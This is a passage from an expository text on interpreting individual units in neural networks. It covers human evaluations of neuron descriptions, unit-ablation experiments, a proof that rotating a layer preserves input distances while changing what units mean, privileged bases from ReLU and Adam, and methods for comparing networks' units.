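*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a human test that meets this condition for image networks. The test covered 100 random units from each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Workers read a description and marked which images showed the concept, with 90 images per unit. A program picked the images most likely to affect the result and weighted the answers to correct for this selection. Each description's score was the correlation between the workers' answers and the unit's activations.

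| Method | Source of the description | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | The concept that best predicts activations over their whole range | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | The best match according to CLIP, a model that links images and text | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language-model agent that can inspect, generate and edit images | 0.12 |
| INVERT | A class or group of classes from the dataset | 0.12 |
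| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model's description of the top images | 0.12 |

These correlations are low. At 0.19, a label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. This is partly due to the test, since workers mislabelled roughly 13% of images in a trial run, and a yes-or-no label can't predict which of two dog images will activate a dog unit more. Still, a description with such a low score would be a poor guide to how the unit responds to a new image.

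The two methods that rely on language models did no better than INVERT, which only chooses from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the methods' focus on the most activating images, which leads to overly specific descriptions. The methods used GPT-4o and a small Llama model, and newer, stronger models might do better. But if they were shown the same 15 images, they would still have no information about how the unit responds to the others.

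A label may also depend on which images the researchers use. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 random samples from the same image collection and relabelled the units of a ResNet-50 with each sample. Network Dissection's labels changed less than CLIP-Dissect's, which were sometimes abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". They suggest reporting a set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs instead of a single best guess.

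This is a sensible precaution, but it can't detect a bias in the collection. Yan and colleagues give the example of a unit in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy lungs but actually responds to a hospital's markings. If the two always occur together in the collection, they occur together in every sample from it, so the wrong label will look stable.

Some of the difficulty of interpreting units comes from the networks themselves. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to predict where a feature would be active in a new image and to describe what it represented. They analysed answers from 377 participants on six vision transformers. Features from general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv3 were harder to interpret than those from classifiers of the same size trained on labelled images. A model's interpretability did not correlate with its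 performance, so a better network won't necessarily have units that are easier to describe.

All these descriptions concern a unit's inputs. A language model can also describe a unit's effect on the output if it is given the right evidence. *ADAG* (2026) uses separate prompts for inputs and outputs. The input prompt contains excerpts with the activating words highlighted, and the output prompt lists possible next words, each with a score from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find such words by amplifying a feature and seeing which words become more likely, or by multiplying the feature by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word. Their output-based descriptions predicted a feature's effects better than input-based ones, and combining the two worked best overall. The output-based descriptions also helped them find inputs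 that activate features that had seemed never to activate.

### Removing units

Researchers can also measure a unit's effect without describing the unit in words. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set a unit's output to zero everywhere in the image, without retraining or otherwise changing the network. They then tested how well the network could still tell one class from all the others, using a balanced test on which guessing would score 50%.

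They studied the 512 units of the last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy on the training images fell when they removed each one alone. Then they removed groups of units and measured accuracy on other images. These are the results for "ski resort":

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
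| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance accuracy is 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. Removing 20 units, about 4% of the layer, almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but barely affected the other classes. Those 20 units alone were also nearly enough to recognise ski resorts. The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing all the other units lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

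One version of Network Dissection used a program to outline the concepts and set its threshold at the top 1% of activations. It matched the four most important units for ski resorts to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues also changed a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The activations of these four units fell, while those of units for beds, heads and sofas rose.

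In the same study, Bau and colleagues also examined a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, in this case of churches. A generator's units can only help to produce a tree, not detect one, because the picture does not exist yet. The researchers chose the 20 units whose activations best matched the trees in the finished pictures and set them to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

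They also switched on 20 units that matched doors. New doors appeared readily in buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The effect of these units therefore depends on the rest of the layer, and a label like "door" doesn't convey that dependence.

### Why a matching label is not a causal role

Bau and colleagues ran the removal experiments because a match between a unit and a concept does not prove that the unit has any effect. One unit in VGG-16 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9%, although the network was never given a label for airplanes. Its activation alone distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% accuracy. This is strong evidence that airplanes activate the unit, but it does not show whether the network uses the unit to recognise an airfield.

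It is just as risky to infer a unit's meaning from its effect. Add a third unit to the toy layer that outputs 1 for every photograph, and suppose that the network answers "dog" whenever

a₁ + a₃ > 1.5

With a dog, the sum is 2, and with a cat it is 1, so the network is always right. If we remove unit 3, the sum never exceeds 1 and the network never answers "dog". Its accuracy falls to chance, as it would if we removed the dog unit. But unit 3 has the same value for every photograph, so it carries no information about dogs. Accuracy falls because removing the unit sets it to a value it never takes. Replacing its value with the one it has for another photograph, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons in GPT-2 XL, would change nothing, so we would not mistake unit 3 for a unit that carries information about dogs.

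Removing a unit can also miss a role it has. Suppose unit 3 is instead an exact copy of the dog unit, and the network answers "dog" whenever a₁ + a₃ > 0.5. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 1 for dogs, so the answers stay the same. Only removing both shows that the network depends on them. Removing units in groups, as Bau and colleagues did, makes this error less likely, but it measures the effect of the whole group rather than of any one unit.

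The two kinds of evidence are most convincing together. The units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts also matched things found at ski resorts, which would be an odd coincidence if removing them had merely disrupted the network. Likewise, removing the generator's units that matched trees made trees disappear from the pictures, as the match predicted.

### What unit labels leave out

Broden, the dataset that supplies Network Dissection's concepts, has gaps. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which is hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is more specific than anything in Broden. Such gaps probably explain why Network Dissection scored only 0.12 on ResNet-50, half the best method's score, in an automated comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues. Both networks in the comparison had learned to distinguish many animal species that Broden has no labels for.

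Some units also need more than one label. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that is active on both horses and dogs, but Network Dissection reports only the best-matching concept. Other methods allow combinations such as "dog or cat", or a weighted sum of concepts. In the same automated comparison, Linear Explanations scored 0.30 on the vision transformer with one concept and 0.35 with an average of 1.8. The gain is small, so polysemantic units (units with several meanings) only partly explain why labels fit badly.

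The opposite problem arises when a network spreads one concept over many units. Network Dissection scores units one at a time, so it will miss a group of units that represent a concept only together. In a generator of kitchen pictures, Bau and colleagues found a unit that predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy, but such windows often appeared without it. The 20 best tree units accounted for only about half the trees, so removing a single "tree unit" would not remove all the trees.

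Even a complete and accurate set of labels would not show how inputs or classes lie relative to one another. We can't tell from the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree" whether VGG-16 represents ski resorts as more like mountain villages or more like forests. Suppose that unit 2 in the toy layer output 10 instead of 1 for outdoor scenes. Its label would still be "outdoors", because Network Dissection sets a separate threshold for each unit. But "dog outdoors", which was equally close to "dog indoors" and "cat outdoors", would now be at squared distances of 100 and 1 from them, and a map of the layer would place the two outdoor photographs together.

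## Why distances between inputs do not determine what units mean

A full set of unit labels does not determine the distances between inputs. The distances do not determine the labels either, and a short argument proves it. The argument covers t-SNE maps, prototype autoencoders and any other summary of a layer that meets the first of its three premises:

1. The summary depends on the activations only through distances between whole activation vectors.
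2. Rotating the layer leaves those distances unchanged.
3. Rotating the layer can change what its units respond to.

If all three are true, two layers can have the same summary even though their units respond to different things. Any rule that infers what unit 1 means from the summary would give the same answer for both layers, so it would be wrong about at least one.

t-SNE meets the first premise because activation vectors enter its formulas only through the distances dᵢⱼ. Once the program has computed the affinities, it works only with those and with positions on the page. The map holds less information than the table of distances, since t-SNE also ignores any constant added to all the squared distances, as Bergam and colleagues showed. Anything that the full table cannot settle is therefore beyond the map as well.

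### Rotation and distance

A rotation replaces each row a(x) of the activation table by a(x)Q. Write v for the difference a(x) − a(y) between two rows. After the rotation, the squared distance between them is

‖a(x)Q − a(y)Q‖² = ‖vQ‖² = (vQ)(vQ)ᵀ

= vQQᵀvᵀ = vvᵀ = ‖v‖²

which is what it was before. The second line uses QQᵀ = I, which follows from QᵀQ = I because Q is square. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, the inputs or the number of units.

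If t-SNE starts from the same positions on the page, it therefore draws the same map for a layer and its rotated copy, apart from rounding errors. Compressing the table with PCA first does not change this, because PCA's directions rotate with the layer. The compressed columns are the same except that some may change sign.

Kriegeskorte and Wei make the same argument about neurons, under the heading "Geometry does not determine tuning". They add that rotations, reflections and shifts are the only transformations that preserve the geometry. The complete table of distances is therefore enough to rebuild the arrangement of the points exactly, but not to place the axes or the zero point. In a layer with 256 units, placing the axes means choosing 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 angles, and the distances determine none of them.

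The distances also don't show how many units carry a distinction. Suppose we replace the toy layer's "dog" unit with 100 units that each output 0.1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. The squared distance between "dog indoors" and "cat indoors" is then 100 × 0.1² = 1, the same as before. Kriegeskorte and Wei mention that researchers who look only at geometry can't tell, among other things, whether a few selective neurons carry the information or a great many share it.

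### The toy layer turned by 45 degrees

The toy layer's unit 1 outputs 1 for dogs, and its unit 2 outputs 1 for outdoor scenes. To turn the layer by 45 degrees, we multiply every row by

Q = [0.71, 0.71; −0.71, 0.71]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the matrix and 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The new unit 1 is 0.71 times "dog" minus 0.71 times "outdoors", and the new unit 2 is 0.71 times their sum.

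| Photograph | Original | Turned by 45 degrees | Turned, with 0.71 added to unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0.71) |
| Dog outdoors | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 1.41) |
| Cat indoors | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| Cat outdoors | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |

In the turned layer, "dog indoors" and "cat outdoors" differ by 1.41 on unit 1 and by 0 on unit 2, so their squared distance is still 2. The other five distances are also unchanged, so the affinities are the same and t-SNE draws the same square.

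Neither unit now signals "dog" or "outdoors". Unit 1 has the same value for a dog outdoors as for a cat indoors, and unit 2 has the same value for a dog indoors as for a cat outdoors. Someone who looked only at the most activating photograph for each unit would see a dog both times and might label both units "dog".

Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU layer could not output the negative value for "cat outdoors". Adding 0.71 to the first unit's value for every photograph gives the values in the last column of the table, which are all zero or more. A ReLU layer could output these values, and the shift does not change the Euclidean distances.

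The next layer can still recover the animal. If u₁ and u₂ are the values in the last column, then

0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂ − 0.5

is 1 for both dogs and 0 for both cats. A network could therefore contain the turned layer and give the same answers as the original. The six distances fit a layer that keeps the animal and the setting in separate units, but they fit this one equally well, so they do not support the conclusion that the layer has a unit for dogs.

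### The same argument for prototypes

A prototype autoencoder does more with its latent vectors than measure distances, because its decoder also turns them into pictures. The argument has to show that the pictures survive the rotation too. Take a trained network of the kind Li and colleagues built, with encoder f, prototypes p₁ to pₘ, decoder g and class weights W. Make a second network from it by setting

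f′(x) = f(x)Q, pⱼ′ = pⱼQ, g′(z) = g(zQᵀ)

and keeping W. The new encoder rotates every latent vector, the prototypes rotate along with them, and the new decoder undoes the rotation before it draws anything.

The distance from an image to a prototype is the same in both networks, by the proof above. The classification error and the two prototype terms of the loss depend on the latent vectors only through these distances, so they keep their values. The reconstruction error does too, because

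g′(f′(x)) = g(f(x)QQᵀ) = g(f(x))

The picture of each prototype is also the same, since g′(pⱼ′) = g(pⱼQQᵀ) = g(pⱼ). The two networks have the same loss, the same predictions, and the same pictures and distances to explain those predictions, and differ only in their latent units.

The toy network with prototypes at "dog indoors" and "cat indoors" shows how large this difference can be. Its "dog" score exceeds its "cat" score by 2a − 1, where a is the first latent unit, so the second unit has no effect. After the 45-degree turn, the prototypes are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), and the difference between the scores is

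1.41a + 1.41b − 1

The network now relies equally on both latent units. "Dog outdoors" is still at squared distances 1 and 2 from the prototypes, and the network still assigns it a 0.73 probability of being a dog.

Li and colleagues' digit network restricts its latent vectors in a way that the toy example does not. Its encoder ends in a sigmoid, which squeezes each output to between 0 and 1, so every latent vector lies inside a 40-dimensional cube. The researchers chose the sigmoid because it let them start the prototypes at random points in the cube. A rotation can move vectors outside the cube, as happens to "dog outdoors" and "cat outdoors" in the toy layer. Training the published design therefore cannot produce some of the rotated networks, although anyone could build them by adding a rotation after the sigmoid.

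This limits which networks training can reach, but it does not help someone who has only the predictions, the distances and the pictures, because those are the same with or without a rotation after the sigmoid. Someone who also knew that the encoder ended in a sigmoid could rule out some rotations, but not reorderings of the encoder's ten output channels, which keep every vector inside the cube. The published design can produce any of the 3,628,800 possible orders exactly if the prototypes and the decoder's weights are reordered to match. If one of the channels responded to the loop of a 6, the network's explanations would be the same whichever channel it was.

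### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

The toy layer's units are perfectly clean by construction, so it shows that a rotation can change what units respond to, but not how much difference this makes in a trained network. Bau and colleagues measured this with Network Dissection.

"Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations" tested the effect of rotating the 256 units of the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The rotation was chosen at random, with every possible rotation equally likely, so each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. Each new unit was then matched to the concept that fit it best, as the original units had been. The number of unique detectors, meaning distinct concepts detected by at least one unit, was 80% lower in the rotated layer. A t-SNE map of the layer would have been the same before and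 after the rotation, because rotation does not change the distances between inputs.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer partially, using fractional powers Qᵅ of the same rotation, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The number of unique detectors fell gradually as α rose. The toy layer also changes gradually. A turn of 10 degrees gives unit 1 the values 0.98, 0.81, 0 and −0.17 for the four photographs, so it is still recognisably a dog unit, and it stops being one only at larger angles. A single rotation that changes some of the units is enough for the argument to hold.

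The rotated layer is just as useful to the network. If the later layers first multiply by Qᵀ, they receive what they received before, so the output is the same. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to use a rotated layer without being given Qᵀ. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, rotated the pooled output and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy on 365 kinds of scene was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained those layers without the rotation and 50.3% for the original network.

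They also repeated the complete rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit in the original layer with the best unit in a rotated copy. The original unit usually matched the concept better. For heads, the rotated unit's top images looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset it matched the concept less well than the original unit. Anyone who inspected only the top images could have missed the effect of the rotation.

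In the first layer of a network, the effect of rotating the units is visible without any labels, because each unit multiplies a small patch of pixels by a grid of weights that people can view as a picture. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows these pictures for a version of AlexNet with 64 first-layer units. Many of the original units are clearly edge detectors, but after a random rotation there is little sign of edges. Several popular methods for comparing networks ignore rotation by design, so they treat the two sets of units as equivalent.

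The 80% figure depends on the concepts in Broden, and some rotated units may respond consistently to things Broden doesn't label. Szegedy and colleagues had also reported evidence that random directions are as easy to interpret as single units. But even if that were true of conv5, the rotated units would still match different concepts from the original ones, as Bau and colleagues say when they set out what each hypothesis predicts. The third premise needs only this change of concepts, so it would hold even if the number of detectors had stayed the same.

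### Other measures of distance

The proof is about Euclidean distance, and both t-SNE and UMAP can work with other measures. A common choice is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = a(x)a(y)ᵀ / (‖a(x)‖ ‖a(y)‖)

Rotation also leaves cosine similarity unchanged. The numerator becomes a(x)QQᵀa(y)ᵀ, where QQᵀ cancels, and the lengths in the denominator stay the same. Shifts, however, can change it. The cosine similarity between "dog indoors" and "dog outdoors" is 0.71 in both the original and the turned layer, but adding 0.71 to unit 1 raises it to 0.80. The ReLU version of the toy layer is therefore not a counterexample for cosine similarity, but the version with a negative value is.

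Using only the order of the similarities does not help either. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) shows that rotating, shifting, or uniformly scaling a representation does not change comparisons based on order.

Manhattan distance is a more serious challenge. It adds up the absolute differences on each unit, like the length of a walk along a street grid, so it depends on which way the streets run:

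| Pairs of photographs | Manhattan distance, original layer | Manhattan distance, turned layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same animal or same setting (four pairs) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Different animal and different setting (two pairs) | 2 | 1.41 |

In the turned layer, all six distances are equal. Someone with these distances could tell the two layers apart, so the rotation argument fails here.

In the toy layer, Manhattan distances even show that the units are clean. The distance from "dog indoors" to "dog outdoors" plus the distance from "dog outdoors" to "cat outdoors" is exactly 2, the same as the direct distance from "dog indoors" to "cat outdoors". With Manhattan distance, this can happen only if every unit's value for "dog outdoors" lies between its values for the other two photographs. The same reasoning applies at each corner of the square, which gives four conditions. A unit that satisfies all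 four must depend on the animal alone, depend on the setting alone, or never vary.

But these distances do not determine what each unit means. Swapping the two columns of the activation table changes unit 1 from "dog" to "outdoors", yet every Manhattan distance stays the same because the same differences are added in another order. Replacing unit 1's value a with 1 − a in the original table also preserves the distances, but the unit is then active for cats instead of dogs. The distances show that some unit separates dogs from cats, but not which unit it is or which animal activates it.

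Even this much depends on distances that add up exactly, which is unlikely in a trained network with hundreds of units. A t-SNE map would lose such sums anyway, because it mostly preserves which inputs are neighbours. More generally, any distance measure that treats all units alike gives the same distances when the units are reordered, so no such measure can identify a particular unit.

A distance measure could weight units differently, for instance counting a difference on unit 1 ten times as much as a difference on unit 2. Swapping the columns would then change the distances. But the information about the units would come from the choice of weights, and whoever made that choice had to know which column was which.

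### Changes that alter the distances

Rotating a layer's output changes the units but preserves the distances between inputs. Other changes of basis alter both without changing the network's predictions. If a layer feeds directly into a linear one, we can multiply its output by any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions, and the next layer's weights by the inverse.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on two small image classifiers. Their predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarities between images changed by an average of 0.13 in the classifier for handwritten digits and 0.05 in the one for small photographs. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of images in both lists, divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.72 for both networks.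 With lists of ten, a score of 0.72 means that about 8.4 neighbours stayed and about 16% changed, not the roughly 28% that Cain reports for the digit network.

A network's predictions therefore do not determine a map of one of its layers, and the map does not determine what the units mean. In practice, the distances are more dependable than this suggests. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out that networks trained from different starting weights tend to have similar Euclidean distances between inputs, because training does not stretch directions arbitrarily. This is a good reason to use a trained layer's actual distances to study how it arranges its inputs.

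### When the real axes are known

One might object that nobody rotated the network. The researcher who draws a map has the real layer and knows which unit is which, so it may seem irrelevant that a rotated layer would give the same map.

The researcher does know the axes, but from the activation table rather than the map. To find out whether unit 17 responds to dogs, they would have to look at column 17 of the table, and after that the map adds no evidence for the label. Similarly, a shopper who knows which two items a bill covers cannot work out their prices from the total and would have to check the price tags.

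A better version of the reply is that training does not produce all rotations equally often. If networks tend to end up with certain axes, perhaps we could guess the units from the map and our knowledge of which axes are common. Khosla and Williams provide evidence that training favours some axes. They took pairs of image classifiers trained from different starting weights, matched their units as well as possible, and measured how strongly the matched units correlated. The correlation fell as they gradually rotated one network. This also happened when the two networks had different designs or were trained on different sets of images.

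So the units of separately trained networks resemble one another more than chance would predict. Someone who had labelled the units of one network might transfer some of the labels to another, but matching the units requires the columns from both networks. The map is the same for the rotated and the unrotated network, so it cannot show whether a network has the usual axes. Any guess about the units would rest entirely on experience with other networks, whose units somebody had to examine individually.

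Assumptions about the values a unit can take would rule out more possibilities. If we knew that every unit in the toy layer outputs either 0 or 1, we could tell from the six Euclidean distances that one unit separates the animals and another separates the settings. As with Manhattan distance, we could not tell which unit does which.

### What the distances do limit

Distances still place limits on how units can behave. The squared distance between two inputs is the sum of their squared differences on all the units, so no unit can differ by more than the whole distance. In a layer with D units, at least one must differ by d/√D or more, because otherwise the squares would add up to less than d²:

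d/√D ≤ largest difference on any one unit ≤ d

The toy layer and its turned copy are at opposite ends of this range. "Dog indoors" and "cat indoors" are 1 apart in both layers. In the original layer, the whole difference is in unit 1, while in the turned layer both units differ by 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The upper limit makes it possible to rule out claims about units without inspecting them individually. If a photograph of a dog and one of a cat have nearly identical activation vectors, no unit in the layer responds very differently to the two. The lower limit is much weaker in a wide layer. With 256 units, it guarantees only that some unit differs by at least a sixteenth of the distance. Both limits require distances measured in the layer itself, because distances on a t-SNE map are not proportional to them.

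The distances also determine whether a linear classifier can separate two groups of the inputs, because rotating the classifier's weights compensates for any rotation of the layer. Kriegeskorte and Wei extend this to noisy responses, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction and the same for every input. Distances alone can therefore support a claim that a layer distinguishes dogs from cats, but not a claim that one of its units does.

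Individual units may still have meaning. In Bau and colleagues' experiment, rotation removed 80% of the unique detectors, which would be hard to explain if the original units were no easier to label than random mixtures. The argument also doesn't undermine the meaning of a prototype unit, because the unit's output is a distance, which rotation preserves, and its picture stays the same.

ProtoPNet has no decoder, but the argument still applies because rotating its patch vectors and prototypes together leaves its similarity scores and the patches it displays unchanged. The argument does not apply to PIP-Net, which uses each channel separately to make its prediction. The first premise is therefore false for PIP-Net, and rotating its channels without undoing the rotation would change its predictions and explanations.

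## Whether individual units are the right thing to interpret

A t-SNE map is the same for a layer and a rotated copy of it, so it cannot show what an individual unit means. A defender of these maps could argue that they lose nothing by ignoring the axes if units are no more meaningful than any other direction in the layer, because the choice of axes is then arbitrary. Whether this argument holds depends on the layer.

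### Random directions and top images

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that score highest on single units with the images that score highest along random directions. Both groups of images had recognisable themes, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by meaning. They concluded that semantic information is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

Top images are a poor way to test whether individual units are the right thing to interpret. Suppose a layer puts photographs of ten kinds of object into ten tight clumps. Along any direction, one clump scores highest and supplies all the top images, so a random direction can look like a detector of lorries even if the clump of buses scores almost as high. The theme the top images share shows that the layer puts similar inputs close together, which is a fact about the rows of the activation table.

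Zhou and colleagues' default hypothesis, based on Szegedy's finding, was that typical directions are interpretable and units are just examples of them. The alternative was that training produces a special basis aligned with meaningful concepts. They scored directions over a whole labelled dataset instead of only the images that activated them most. When they rotated a layer of AlexNet, the number of concept detectors fell sharply, which favours the special basis but does not explain why a network should have one.

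### Functions that act on one unit at a time

If a layer feeds straight into the next set of weights, its axes are arbitrary, because those weights can undo any rotation. But real networks put a function such as ReLU between one set of weights and the next, and ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the layer can change what the network computes. Suppose a layer computes (1, −1) before ReLU. ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If we first rotate the layer by 45 degrees, with the same Q as in the toy example of dogs and cats, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Reordering the units can still be undone after ReLU, because ReLU applies the same function to every unit.

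A basis that the architecture or the training makes special in this way is called a privileged basis. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested how much such a basis matters to a trained network. They took a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy, multiplied the first layer's values by a random rotation before ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to each later layer in turn.

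Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as when Brown and colleagues replaced the same layers with random, untrained weights. Rotating only one layer also raised the error significantly, and the increase was larger for deeper layers.

The retrained AlexNet, by contrast, lost almost no accuracy after a rotation, because Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's output after ReLU, and the next layer's weights can reverse that. Brown and colleagues rotated before ReLU, so ReLU then discarded the wrong information.

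*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) shows more directly that the activation function makes the axes special. Bird trained small autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR, but applied functions such as tanh along axes that did not coincide with the units. Activation vectors in these networks should line up with the function's axes if the function is responsible for the alignment, and with the units if something else is.

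To find out, Bird takes two of the axes and sweeps a direction b(θ) through the plane that contains them, like a spotlight. At each angle he counts the share of activation vectors that point roughly the same way:

share(θ) = (number of inputs x with cos(a(x), b(θ)) ≥ 0.9) / (number of inputs)

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If the vectors cluster around the axes, the share rises each time the spotlight passes an axis and falls in between.

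In the trained networks, the share rose and fell in step with the axes of the activation function. It showed no such pattern for the units, for random axes, or before training. Bird left out normalisation and other things that might favour particular axes. He also put no activation function before the layer he measured, so the function could not have pushed the vectors towards its axes directly, and it was training that had moved them there.

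These networks are small, and alignment with an axis does not show that the axis has a meaning. Bird found a few axes that seemed to respond to sky and water, vehicles, or eyes, but he picked them by hand and calls the interpretations subjective. Khosla and Williams write that, as far as anyone can tell, most hidden units are not semantically meaningful, though networks still need them.

The reply therefore fails for a layer whose activation function acts on each unit separately. That function determines what is kept and what is discarded at each unit, so a method that ignores the units misses part of how the network works, whether or not each unit has a meaning we can name.

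### The residual stream of a transformer

The case against interpreting individual units is much stronger for the residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The residual stream is a list of numbers that the transformer keeps at each position in a text. Each processing step reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. The activation functions that give units a privileged basis act inside these steps, not on the stream itself.

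Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that one could rotate a transformer's residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get the same model with completely different coordinates. The one exception in a standard transformer is the normalisation step, which depends slightly on the choice of coordinates, and they could remove this dependence without making the model worse.

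The stream's design therefore gives it no privileged basis, but trained models have one anyway. The engineer Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same in a model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values. If the basis were arbitrary, anything large would be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

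They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. For the coordinates h₁ to h_D of one activation vector, with mean m and variance s²,

kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − m)⁴ / s⁴

The coordinates of a vector pointing in a random direction have a kurtosis of 3 on average, the same as numbers drawn from a bell curve. If only one of a vector's 1,280 coordinates were nonzero, the kurtosis would be nearly 1,280. The trained model's vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 when the same vectors were randomly rotated.

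Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations built into every read from and write to the residual stream. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3. A transformer therefore doesn't need special axes there to perform well. By elimination, they suspected that the special axes in ordinary models come from Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately, so it treats the existing axes differently from other directions.

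Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in a forum post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. Both runs reached the same loss, but excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent. Caples and Neuhaus call this conclusive. It is convincing for a model of that size, but it doesn't rule out other contributing causes in models thousands of times larger.

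The large coordinates look like a side effect of training, and neither study shows that they stand for anything. Ignoring single coordinates of the stream therefore loses little about what the model represents. But a coordinate with very large values can dominate the distances and distort a map, so it helps to check for such coordinates before drawing one.

### Whether different networks find the same units

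A basis can be special within one network without any other network sharing it. Two towns may both need street grids, and still lay them out at different angles. Most methods for comparing networks cannot detect such a difference, because they ignore rotation:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a table of distances between inputs for each network and compares the tables.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does much the same with dot products between activation vectors.
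- Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains.

For activation tables X and Y with the same number of columns, centred and scaled to the same overall size, the Procrustes distance is

min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations Q

The toy layer of dogs and cats and its copy turned by 45 degrees are identical by all three measures.

Khosla and Williams wanted a measure that notices rotation but ignores the order of the units, since the numbering of units is arbitrary. If both layers have the same number of units, one can pair each unit with a partner in the other layer and average the correlations, using the pairing that gives the highest average. Soft matching extends this to layers of different sizes by letting a unit divide its match among several partners:

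score = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of one layer and unit j of the other, and Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the share of the match assigned to that pair. Each unit has the same total share as the others in its layer, and all the shares add up to 1. The toy layer scores 1 when compared with itself and 0.71 when compared with its turned copy.

The equal shares prevent a large layer from looking similar to everything. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-unit layers with nothing in common and a six-unit layer that contains both. If each unit in a small layer were matched to its best partner, both small layers would match the large one perfectly. Under soft matching, each scores 0.5 because half the large layer has no counterpart in it.

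By this measure, separately trained image classifiers match better in their own bases than after a random rotation. Brown and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They paired the units of networks trained from different starting weights and found that the match was far from perfect. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved it. At all but the narrowest width, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

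The two studies use different standards. Khosla and Williams compared the units with randomly rotated ones and found that the original units match better, whereas Brown and colleagues tested whether networks arrive at one common basis and found that they do not.

Networks agree more if they share their early layers. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the remaining layers from scratch, the two networks' later units matched significantly better. This held for a convolutional network and for a vision transformer.

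Whether a method ignores rotation can change the result of a comparison. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs, in three regions of the visual system. A standard method, which predicts the brain's responses from weighted combinations of units, found little difference between the networks or between the regions. With soft matching, convolutional networks matched the region associated with recognising objects better than transformers did, and all four networks matched that region better than the other two regions. This fits what neuroscientists expected, but each "unit" in a brain scan is a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons, so the result provides little evidence about single cells.

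### Three features in two units

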